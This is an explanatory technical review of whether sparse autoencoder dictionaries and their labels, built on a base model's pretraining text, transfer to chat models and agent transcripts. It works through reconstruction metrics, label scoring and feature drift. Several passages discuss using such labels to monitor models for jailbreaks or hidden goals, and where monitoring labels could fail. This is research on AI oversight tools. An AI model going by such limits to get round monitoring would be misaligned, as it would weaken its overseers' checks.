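# Do sparse autoencoder labels made on pretraining text hold on chat, instruction and agent text?

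## What is a labelled latent, and what changes between web text and chat?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that researchers use to break the internal activity of a language model into parts that people can name. Each part is called a latent. Most latents have a label, a short phrase such as "error messages in Java programs" that a second language model writes after looking at text on which the latent is active. A researcher can then look up which latents are active at some point in a conversation and read their labels instead of several thousand raw numbers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's dictionaries on its Gemma 3 models, lists several hoped-for uses, including detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and checking models for hidden goals.

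Those uses concern assistants and agents, but the dictionaries and labels mostly come from pretraining text, which is the kind of web pages, books and code used to train a base model before further training turns it into a chat model. It takes experiments to find out whether a label that fits a latent on web pages still fits it in a conversation or partway through an agent's work. That question includes several smaller ones that are easy to confuse.

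### Activations and the dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, called activations. The residual stream is the version of this vector that accumulates across layers. Each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it, so the residual stream at layer 12 is the sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed. Single entries in the vector are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Dictionaries rest on the working hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions (combinations of entries), and that only a few concepts are present on any given token.

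Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to pull interpretable directions out of a one-layer model. A year later Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. The machinery is simple. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of latent strengths $f(x)$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

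$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row per latent. The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero, so that most latents stay silent. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one latent adds back, in proportion to how strongly it fires. There are far more latents than entries in $x$: the Gemma 3 dictionaries run from about 16,000 latents to a million. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

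$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. Gao and colleagues keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, while McDougall and colleagues give each latent its own threshold and penalise the number of latents that exceed their thresholds. In all these designs, the loss is averaged over the training text and has no term for meaning. Representing a direction that rarely appears in that text therefore reduces the loss very little.

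A small example shows the consequence. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions with biases of −5, −5 and −0.2, let $\sigma$ replace negative numbers with zero, and set the decoder bias to zero. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes −2, −1 and 4.8. Only the third latent fires, the decoder returns (2.88, 3.84), and the squared error is 0.04. The activation (4, −3) has the same length but is at right angles to the third direction. The encoder computes −1, −8 and −0.2, so no latent fires, the decoder returns (0, 0), and the squared error is 25. If the training text produced only activations like (3, 4), the dictionary would appear accurate, and this failure would go unnoticed until other text produced an activation like (4, −3).

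### Measuring the fit

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. It is 0.5 over the two activations above. Real dictionaries have a much higher L0, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for dictionaries, advises comparing them at L0 values between 20 and 200.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

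$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation over the text. In the toy case the errors sum to 25.04 and the spread around the mean is 25, so explained variance is about zero, even though one of the two reconstructions is nearly perfect. The denominator also depends on the text, so the same dictionary on the same model can get different values on two corpora partly because one corpus is more varied.

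Loss recovered looks past the activations to the model's predictions. Researchers let the model predict the next token three times: untouched, with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in its place. Writing $H_{orig}$, $H^*$ and $H_0$ for the three prediction losses, the measure is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

If the loss were 2.0 for the original model, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with the residual stream zeroed, the dictionary would recover 98 per cent of the loss. This number makes the reconstruction seem better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. For example, Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, but with the reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining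 compute.

All of these numbers describe a dictionary on a particular body of text. McDougall and colleagues compute theirs on 2,048 sequences from the pretraining distribution, excluding padding and start- and end-of-sequence tokens from the averages. This is a reasonable way to compare dictionaries, but it doesn't measure how they perform on conversations.

### How a label comes about

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of using one language model to explain the parts of another. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 describe individual neurons of GPT-2 and then score its own descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline that does the same for sparse autoencoder dictionaries, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Its steps are typical.

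They first run the model over a 10-million-token sample of RedPajama-v2, a pretraining collection, and record where each latent fires. Next they show a language model 40 snippets on which the latent fires, each 32 tokens long with the firing tokens highlighted, and ask for a short description, which becomes the label. Finally they give a language model the label but not the activations, and ask it to predict where the latent fires in other snippets. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used the same pipeline on the Pile and FineWeb, which are also pretraining collections.

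The scoring step has three common forms. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. In detection, it answers yes or no to whether a whole snippet fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the label. A common summary of yes-or-no answers is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of firing snippets the scorer accepts and the share of silent snippets it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

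The same corpus supplies both the snippets used to write the label and the snippets used to test it. The test snippets are "held out" in the sense that the labelling model was not given them when it wrote the label, but they are the same kind of text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) still follows this practice, drawing both the 10 documents behind each label and the 50 that check it from its own training corpus. A good score therefore shows that a label predicts when the latent fires on snippets like those used to write it.

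Even within one corpus, the choice of snippets changes the label. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest examples all concerned buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The neat label based on those examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing. Snippets from the latent's whole range of activation strengths also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and a messier label that covered them scored 0.95.

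Snippets on which the latent does not fire matter just as much, and they get less attention. Gao and colleagues recall a case from the work of Bills and colleagues in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still scored well because random snippets seldom contain the word, so the test almost never included a "stop" on which the unit did not fire. On text with many such cases, the label would do badly even though the model had not changed. This seems to be one of the likelier ways for a label that scores well on web text to fail in chat, where a few stock phrases recur constantly.

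Some latents rarely or never fire on the labelling corpus. For a Gemma 2 dictionary with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent never fired on their RedPajama sample, against 1 per cent on a version of the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data. For latents that did fire, median detection scores were similar, at 0.74 and 0.76. But both corpora are pretraining text, so the comparison tests only a small shift in the type of text.

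Individual labels' scores can also change a lot between corpora when the average barely moves. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored labels on the Pile, a second web corpus called C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. For a small model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but individual latents' scores on one corpus were nearly unrelated to their scores on another. Scores were similarly unstable between random samples of the same corpus. If a single latent's label scores worse on chat than on web text, that is therefore weak evidence that the label holds less well on chat, unless the researcher also knows how much its score varies between two samples of web text.

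The absolute level of these scores also calls for caution. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, the public site where many researchers look up labels. The software had marked more tokens on silent snippets (3.6 on average) than on firing ones (1.9). A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks, given the number that silent snippets carry, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the label reached 0.838. Labels do carry some information, though. On snippets without this kind of giveaway, one scorer's predictions correlated with true firing at 0.331 when it had the real label and at 0.013 when it had another latent's label. Chen did not find that published rankings are wrong, but the result is a reason not to read a score of 0.84 as "84 per cent right about the latent".

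### One message in three kinds of text

On a web page, advice to free disk space by deleting old backups might read, "Running out of room? Old backups are often to blame. Delete anything older than a month."

In a chat, the model might receive a marker that opens the user's turn, the words "my disk is full, what can I get rid of?", a marker that closes the turn and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. It then writes, "You can delete backups older than a month." The markers are called control tokens. A chat template places them in a fixed layout when it converts a list of messages, each with a role and some content, into a sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's library documentation, explains that the model still continues a single sequence. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different control tokens, and either performs much worse with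 the wrong ones.

An agent transcript on the same subject starts with descriptions of the available tools, usually as structured data listing their names, arguments and purposes. An instruction follows, perhaps "keep the server's disk below 80 per cent". After some reasoning and a long file listing, the model writes `{"name": "delete_files", "arguments": {"path": "/backups/october"}}`. The model cannot run the tool itself. Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains that the developer's software carries out the call and appends the result to the history as a string. Here the result might be just "14".

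A latent for backups and disk space could reasonably fire on all three texts, and a label describing it that way would pass. But on the web page, the model is predicting a stranger's prose. The chat has two parties, one of which is the model, and the meaning of a sentence depends on whose turn it is in. In the transcript, deletion is an action rather than a topic. A safety monitor has to distinguish a paragraph about deleting files from a command that deletes them, and a label based on web snippets may never have needed to reflect that difference.

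The instruction that authorizes or forbids the command can also appear thousands of tokens earlier, while the labelling model received only 32 tokens at a time. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to give poor descriptions of latents that track longer contexts.

Most of these traits appear in both web text and chat, only in different proportions, since pretraining text includes forum threads, interviews and a great deal of structured data. Control tokens come closest to being an exception.

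### Three things that can change

When somebody applies a web label to a chat model, it helps to ask which parts of the arrangement have moved.

The text, the model's weights and the corpus used to write the label can each change separately. Only the text changes when the same base model and dictionary run on conversations instead of web pages. To isolate a change in the weights, a researcher can give a base model and its chat version the same web page. Any difference in the latents then comes from fine-tuning, the further training that separates the two models. If the researcher instead keeps the model, dictionary and text fixed and rewrites the label from chat snippets, the label changes but the latent does not.

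A team that applies a dictionary trained on web text to a chat model's conversations changes both the text and the model's weights but keeps the old label. If the label is then wrong, the team cannot tell whether fine-tuning altered the latent, whether conversations contain inputs the label never covered, or whether the label was too broad from the start. Relabelling is cheap (Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their pipeline at 200 dollars per million latents), but a new label cannot make a dictionary represent something it lacks. That would require retraining on other text, which changes the dictionary.

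### Four senses of "keeping its meaning"

The claim that a latent keeps its meaning can refer to any of four findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the dictionary still reconstructs activations well. Explained variance and loss recovered on the new text are enough to check this, but they measure the dictionary as a whole. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both note that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, yet offer no insight. A dictionary can reconstruct chat activations well even if individual latents represent quite different things there than on web text.

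A more specific finding is that a latent fires on the same kinds of input. Researchers can test this without a label by running two models over the same passages and comparing where the latent fires, or by comparing the web and chat snippets that activate it most strongly. After fine-tuning, a latent that responded to apologies in novels might respond mostly to an assistant declining requests.

A stable latent can have a poor label, so whether the label still predicts firing has to be tested separately. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested public labels by writing new sentences and checking whether the latent fired. One latent in the model Qwen3-4B was labelled as responding to English negative contractions ending in "n't", but it fired on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". A corpus in which "can't" dominated would not have exposed the error. Another latent, in Gemma 2 2B, fired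 on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but not on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door. Scores also depend on the kind of test. At a late layer of Qwen3-4B, public labels scored 0.65 at predicting firing on existing text, but 0.09 when used to write new text that would make the latent fire.

Finally, a latent can have the same effect on the model's output. Researchers can test this only by forcing the latent up or down and observing what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words connected with reputation when they forced it on, although the text on which it fired had no simple description. Across many latents, scores for predicting firing and scores for predicting effects had a slight negative correlation. So even on web text, a label that predicts firing well may predict effects poorly. Anyone who steers a model by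 forcing latents on needs evidence about effects. Monitoring that only reads latents doesn't need this evidence, but it does need labels that predict firing on the monitored conversations and transcripts.

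## Can a base model's dictionary reconstruct a chat model's activations?

For most pairs of models that researchers have tried, a base model's dictionary can reconstruct the chat model's activations, at least in the middle layers and with a few awkward tokens left out. Good reconstruction is the weakest of the four senses in which a latent can keep its meaning, but it has to come first because the dictionary's labels are of little use on activations it can't reconstruct.

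Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and most released dictionaries are still trained on base models. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released dictionaries for seven Qwen models, six of them base models. Anyone who wants to study the chat versions of those six has to reuse the base model's dictionary or train a new one.

### Swapping dictionaries

In July 2024 four researchers ran an experiment on this question that later papers often cite. They used three base models and their chat versions: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. They trained a dictionary for each of the six models on Pile text, using residual stream activations from a middle layer. Then they applied each dictionary to the other model in its pair and compared it with that model's own dictionary. The test text was 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile without chat formatting, so the comparison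 varied the model's weights but not the kind of text.

These are the results on the three chat models, with the "added loss" column giving the rise in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | L0 | Added loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | base model | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
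| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat model | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base model | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2B | chat model | 60 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2B | base model | 219 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

On Mistral, replacing the chat model's own dictionary with the base model's barely raises the loss. But the base model's dictionary leaves 39.1 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, against 30.8 per cent for the chat model's own, even though it uses a quarter more latents per token.

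On Qwen the two measures conflict, because the base dictionary explains much less of the variation but does less damage to the model's predictions. Chat training had made Qwen worse at predicting web text (a loss of 2.99, against 2.29 for the base model), and the base dictionary may do less damage because it pulls the activations back towards the base model's, which suit web text better. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the smaller damage is partly a result of the dictionary's failure to represent what chat training had changed.

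The base model's dictionary fails to reconstruct the chat model's activations for Gemma. Using it raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, close to the 12.45 that results from deleting the activation. Explained variance was negative, which means the reconstruction was further from the actual activations than a constant guess at their average would have been. The researchers traced this to the weights, which differ far more between Gemma's base and chat versions than in the other pairs.

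### A few enormous activations

Every figure in that table excludes a small group of tokens with unusually long activations. The researchers scaled the activations so that their average length was the square root of the number of entries in each (64 for Mistral), then dropped any longer than a cutoff (200 for Mistral). In Mistral's chat model, this removed 0.22 per cent of tokens. Just over half of these were the marker that opens a text, and nearly all the rest were newlines. In Gemma, every dropped token was the opening marker. In Qwen's chat model, all the dropped tokens other than opening markers were within the first ten positions.

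With these outlier tokens put back, the base dictionary's explained variance on Mistral's chat model fell from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent, and its added loss rose from 0.10 to 0.14. On Qwen, explained variance fell to −160 per cent and the added loss nearly tripled, to 0.70. Results for the chat models' own dictionaries hardly changed, because their training data included such activations. The base dictionary's average squared error on Mistral's chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350. If the outliers account for the whole rise, their average error is about 250,000 times the usual error.

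*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces these extreme activations to early layers, which write very large values into a few entries of the vector at certain positions. Later layers use those positions as attention sinks, which attention heads can attend to when there is nothing particular to retrieve. The values depend little on the content of the text, so leaving them out is reasonable when testing whether a dictionary represents concepts. But an error at such a position spreads, because many later tokens attend to it. Anyone who inserts a borrowed dictionary into a running model therefore has to find these tokens and leave their activations unchanged. The Qwen Team still filters out activations with extreme norms during training, and found them most often on the first token of a sequence.

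Outliers can also push the score the other way. When a dictionary has learned to rebuild them, they make it appear far better than it is. Let $w$ be the share of all variation that lies along the single direction with the most variation. Then the unexplained share $U$ splits into two parts:

$$U_{total} = w\,U_{main} + (1-w)\,U_{rest}$$

In the models with massive activations, $w$ can exceed 0.9, and dictionaries reconstruct that one direction almost perfectly. $U_{main}$ is therefore close to zero, and the unexplained share of the total is about $(1-w)\,U_{rest}$. For GPT-2, $w$ is 0.97 and about 14 per cent of the other variation goes unexplained. That is only 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.4 per cent, of the total, so the dictionary appears to explain 99.6 per cent. Delisle and Tan's most extreme case is Qwen-2.5-7B, where a dictionary explained 99.96 per cent of the total variation but missed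 33 per cent of the variation outside the main direction.

Dropping the first token doesn't always fix this. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the main direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 per cent. An explained variance figure for a borrowed dictionary therefore means little unless readers know which tokens it covers.

### The cheap repair

The July 2024 team also tried to fix the outlier problem by training Mistral's base dictionary further on activations from the chat model. They used 5 million tokens, compared with the 800 million they had used to train a dictionary from scratch. With outliers included, explained variance rose from 32.2 to 65.4 per cent, close to the 69.4 per cent of the chat model's own dictionary. The further-trained dictionary also used fewer latents per token, 86 against 101. The same method worked on Qwen with 2.5 million tokens.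 The team did not try it on Gemma, the only pair for which a fix was really necessary.

This repair again used text from the Pile, so the dictionary adapted to the chat model's weights but not to conversations. Training dictionaries on chat text is a separate remedy. The team did not check whether the repaired latents were as interpretable as those in a dictionary trained from scratch. Further training can change a latent's encoder and decoder, so its old label should be rechecked even if the reconstruction is good.

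### From web pages to replies

To test text closer to a chat model's normal use than web pages, the team had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training assistants. They measured reconstruction separately on the user prompts and the replies, again excluding outliers.

| Text | Explained variance, chat model's dictionary | Explained variance, base dictionary |
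|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| User prompts | 62.6% | 52.3% |
| Replies | 54.4% | 49.7% |

Both dictionaries do worse on conversations. On the replies, the change of text alone lowered the explained variance of the chat model's own dictionary by 14.8 points, and switching to the base model's dictionary lowered it by another 4.7. On the user prompts, switching dictionaries had the larger effect, at 10.3 points compared with 6.6 for the change of text. Fifty instructions are too few for a firm conclusion, and explained variance isn't strictly comparable between texts. A 2026 experiment, described in the next section, separates the effects of text and model more carefully.

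Measuring loss recovered against a baseline of zeros can hide substantial disruption, as the loss figures from the same replies show. Mistral's untouched loss on its own replies was only 0.16 per token, because it chose the most likely token every time and was then scored on those choices. With the base dictionary in place, the loss tripled to 0.49, which means the probability the model typically gave each token fell from 85 to 61 per cent. The chat model's own dictionary did little better, with a loss of 0.46. Yet the base dictionary's loss recovered is 97.42 per cent, because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 12.92. A dictionary that cut the typical probability to 24 per cent would still score 90 per cent.

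The July 2024 team acknowledged that replacing activations with zeros is an unrealistic baseline. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the average activation instead, so a score of 0 means the reconstruction does no better than one fixed vector. Either that baseline or the compute comparison that Gao and colleagues made for GPT-4 would be more informative for a dictionary trained on a different model, but most of the evidence on transfer consists of changes in loss or the share of loss recovered relative to the zero baseline.

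On user prompts, the base dictionary recovered 99.95 per cent of Mistral's loss and the chat model's own dictionary recovered 100.9 per cent. A figure above 100 means that the reconstruction predicted the user's words better than the true activations did. For Qwen, the base dictionary recovered 104 per cent. Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found the same effect on Gemma 2 9B in *Gemma Scope*, the paper for Google's Gemma 2 dictionaries. They attribute it to chat training, which trains a model to write good replies but not to keep predicting users' words well. Loss is therefore a poor test of a dictionary on user prompts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to detect jailbreaks there.

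### Newer models, and the last layer

Lieberum and colleagues also repeated the main comparison on Gemma 2 9B, with better controls. They trained new dictionaries on the chat model, using pretraining documents wrapped in the chat format, and tested both sets on 1,024 replies that the model wrote to prompts from an instruction-tuning dataset. The base dictionaries added only slightly more loss than the chat ones. The gap in unexplained variance was wider than the gap in loss, as on Mistral. Rescaling the chat model's activations to the base model's average size did not help, so the difference in size doesn't explain the shortfall by itself.

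These measurements suggest that chat training mostly reweights directions the base model already had and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A base dictionary that lacked the new directions would explain less variance but do almost as well on the prediction measure. The measurements can't confirm this hypothesis, but it fits every pair in the 2024 table that transferred at all. If it is true, it is a problem for safety work, because a rare direction with a small average effect on the next token may be the one that someone wants to monitor.

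The failure with the first Gemma 2B did not recur with Gemma 2 2B. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) inserted a base dictionary into both versions of Gemma 2 2B and measured the added loss over 409,000 tokens of web text. It was 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. These increases are close, though neither is small.

*Llama Scope* (2024) tests base dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on the chat version, using 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with assistants. Neither the added loss nor L0 got noticeably worse, except at the last layer. At one middle layer, the added loss was lower on the chat model (0.090) than on the base model (0.162). The paper cautions that this may not mean a better fit, since the conversations may be easier to predict, even from an imperfectly reconstructed activation.

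The problem at the last layer also appears in a quite different kind of model. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained matching dictionaries on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B at six depths. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In the instruction-tuned model, the two sets of dictionaries behaved almost identically at layers 1 to 23, but the base dictionary did clearly worse at layer 27, the deepest. The gap at that layer was large on replies to instructions.

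*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested one of the Qwen Team's base dictionaries on last-layer activations from the Qwen3-1.7B chat model. Over 549 items that the model had refused or answered wrongly, the dictionary explained on average only 0.50 of the variance. An earlier check had given 0.82, but it had mistakenly read the activations four layers too early. Transfer scores can therefore depend heavily on where the activations are measured.

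Base dictionaries generally transfer to chat models in the early and middle layers of several model families, but they transfer poorly in the layer nearest the output. It makes sense that reconstruction is worst there, because the last layers turn what the model has computed into a choice of words, and chat training changes that choice directly.

### Fine-tuning for maths and code

A team on an AI safety course followed up the July 2024 work with two models fine-tuned for specialised tasks rather than as general assistants: a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths and a first-generation Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code. The Gemma model had started from the chat version, so two rounds of fine-tuning separated it from the base model its dictionary was trained on. The team tested each dictionary on text from that dictionary's own training data, so again only the model weights differed.

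Before using any dictionary, the team measured the cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' raw activations on the same tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averaged 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. The base model's dictionary also reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations better for Mistral than for Gemma. Between the base and fine-tuned Mistral models, the added loss barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.16, while explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58. For Gemma, the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21 and explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27.

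They then tested latents individually, which they had not done in the earlier swap. For 1,000 sampled latents in each dictionary, they recorded how strongly each one fired on every token in the base model and in the fine-tuned model, and correlated each latent's two lists of values. The mean correlation was 0.958 for Mistral. For Gemma it was 0.39, but about 10 per cent of the latents had correlations above 0.8.

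Where latents fire is better evidence about their meaning than any reconstruction score. Mistral's dictionary lost ten points of explained variance, but most of its latents still fired in the same places. On Gemma the reconstruction was useless, but a minority of latents may have kept their old firing pattern. The team said this last result could be noise.

The result has limits even for Mistral. Correlation ignores scale, so a latent that always fires twice as strongly in one model as in the other still scores 1. The team did not read or test the labels, and they used web text rather than the maths problems the model was fine-tuned to solve. They also reported very high agreement between the models in the output words that each latent promotes, but later corrected this claim. They had multiplied the same dictionary direction by each model's output matrix, so the agreement showed only that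 fine-tuning had left the matrix nearly unchanged.

In the team's sample, 48 per cent of Gemma's latents never fired on the base model, but nearly all of these fired on the fine-tuned model. In a sample of 100 such latents, the new firing was very weak. Still, a latent that never fires on the text used for labelling provides no examples from which to write a label, and thousands of such latents became active on the fine-tuned model.

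### Why the labels need their own test

The toy dictionary from the previous section shows how a label can become wrong while reconstruction stays good. Its third latent fires at 4.8 on the activation (3, 4), and the reconstruction has a squared error of 0.04. Suppose the base model produces this activation when a text mentions deleting files, and the latent is labeled accordingly. Now suppose fine-tuning leads the model to produce (3, 4) when a user asks for permission to do something instead. The latent still fires at 4.8 and the error is still 0.04, because both depend only on the vector. But the label is now wrong, because it describes the texts that produced this vector in the base model.

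A dictionary can get a high reconstruction score by matching the mean and covariance of the activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained a dictionary on a tiny two-layer transformer, then fed it random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The dictionary explained between 94 and 98 per cent of the noise's variance, even though noise has no meaning for a label to describe. Noise may be easier to reconstruct in this model than in a large one, because each activation has only 64 entries.

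The same dictionary failed on another copy of the network trained from a different random start, with explained variance below zero. Rotating that copy's activations brought the score back to within 0.025 of the original. A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so its activations stay aligned with the base model's axes unless fine-tuning moves the weights a long way. This alignment may be much of the reason base dictionaries transfer to chat models. Transfer is therefore good evidence that chat training left the geometry mostly in place, but it does not show that each direction still represents the same thing.

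Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that about 70 per cent of latents differ between two training runs on the same model and data. The two resulting dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well, so a reconstruction score is not enough to decide which set of labels to trust.

Latents can change considerably even when the activations barely do. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and compared each with the original model, using 100 held-out examples per task for the three main tasks. The original was already a chat model, so this tests further training, not the step from base to chat. After training on an inference task, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the latent strengths computed from them had a similarity of only 0.557. After training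 to refuse harmful requests, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707. Earlier layers changed much less.

A latent may fire more or less often because the fine-tuned model represents something different, so a drop like that doesn't mean that the labels went wrong. It does show that the 0.965 similarity for the maths model was not enough to establish whether the labels held without the latent-by-latent check. That check used web text and Chopra's used the task itself, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

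A latent can still be useful when the dictionary reconstructs activations poorly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that an intervention using selected latents flipped the outcome in all 30 test cases, at the layer of Qwen3-1.7B where the base model's dictionary explained only half the variance. The paper treats this causal test, rather than the reconstruction score, as the decisive support for those latents.

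Researchers often use the transfer result to justify applying base dictionaries to chat models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety behaviour and language identity overlap inside models, cites the July 2024 experiment and its Gemma 2 replication as the reason for applying base dictionaries directly to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. That is sensible for reconstructing activations in the middle of the network. But the study uses dictionaries from all 42 layers, and borrowed dictionaries did badly at the last layer in Llama, Dream and Qwen3. Neither of the cited experiments tested any labels on the chat model.

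## Does a latent fire on the same things after fine-tuning?

Some latents fire on the same things after fine-tuning and others don't. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that base dictionaries transfer well because fine-tuning mostly keeps the base model's directions and changes when, and how strongly, the model uses them. They call this change feature drift. If they are right, labels written from the base model's behaviour can stop describing when the latents fire.

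### Separating the text from the weights

Galichin and colleagues studied six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B parameters, Llama 3 at 3B and 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layers at roughly 35, 55 and 75 per cent of each base model's depth, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a pretraining collection. Each dictionary keeps the 100 strongest latents on a token. The chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with assistants.

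Unexplained variance rose by about 5 points when the base model's input changed from web text to chat text. It rose by another 2 to 3 points when the text stayed the same but the activations came from the chat model. Dictionaries trained on the chat models and on chat text did about 9 points better than those borrowed from the base models, even though they were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

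So the unfamiliar text did more damage than the changed weights, as it did on the replies in the small Mistral test from 2024. But the share of damage attributed to each depends on which change is made first, and Galichin and colleagues did not test the fourth combination, the chat model on web text. In the Mistral test, borrowing a dictionary did more damage on the Pile than on replies, so the order can matter.

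The Qwen models lost very little at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' pretraining data. If so, the gap between base and chat models depends on the model family, and results from Qwen may not hold for Gemma or Llama.

### Two ratios

The July 2024 team had attributed transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models in each pair over the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama, so any difference in activations came from the weights. They rescaled the activations to a common size and kept only the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0 per cent of tokens in the early layers, 17.1 per cent in the middle layers and 12.7 per cent in the late layers (medians across models).

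On these tokens they computed two numbers. The Explained Ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat model's activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

$$ER = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\ \hat{x}_{chat})}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\ x_{base})}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $\hat{x}_{chat}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of $x_{chat}$. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is, so the dictionary has captured something about the chat model that the base activation alone does not provide.

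The Intersection Ratio compares the sets of latents that fire in the two models on the same token:

$$IR = \frac{|f_{base} \cap f_{chat}|}{|f_{base} \cup f_{chat}|}$$

It is 1 if exactly the same latents fire and 0 if none are shared.

The toy dictionary from the first section illustrates both ratios. Its latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases of −5, −5 and −0.2. Suppose that on some token the base model's activation is (3, 4) and the chat model's is (10, 0), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. Only the third latent fires on the base activation. On the chat activation, the first fires at 5 and the third at 5.8, so the reconstruction is (8.48, 4.64) and the squared error is 23.84. The squared distance between the two activations is 49 + 16 = 65, so the Explained Ratio is 23.84 / 65, or 0.37. One latent fires in both models and two fire in at least one, so the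 Intersection Ratio is 0.5.

Across the models and layers, the Explained Ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the Intersection Ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 latents fire in each model, about 67 fire in both at an Intersection Ratio of 0.5, and about 18 at 0.1. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat models express their new behaviour by recombining old latents.

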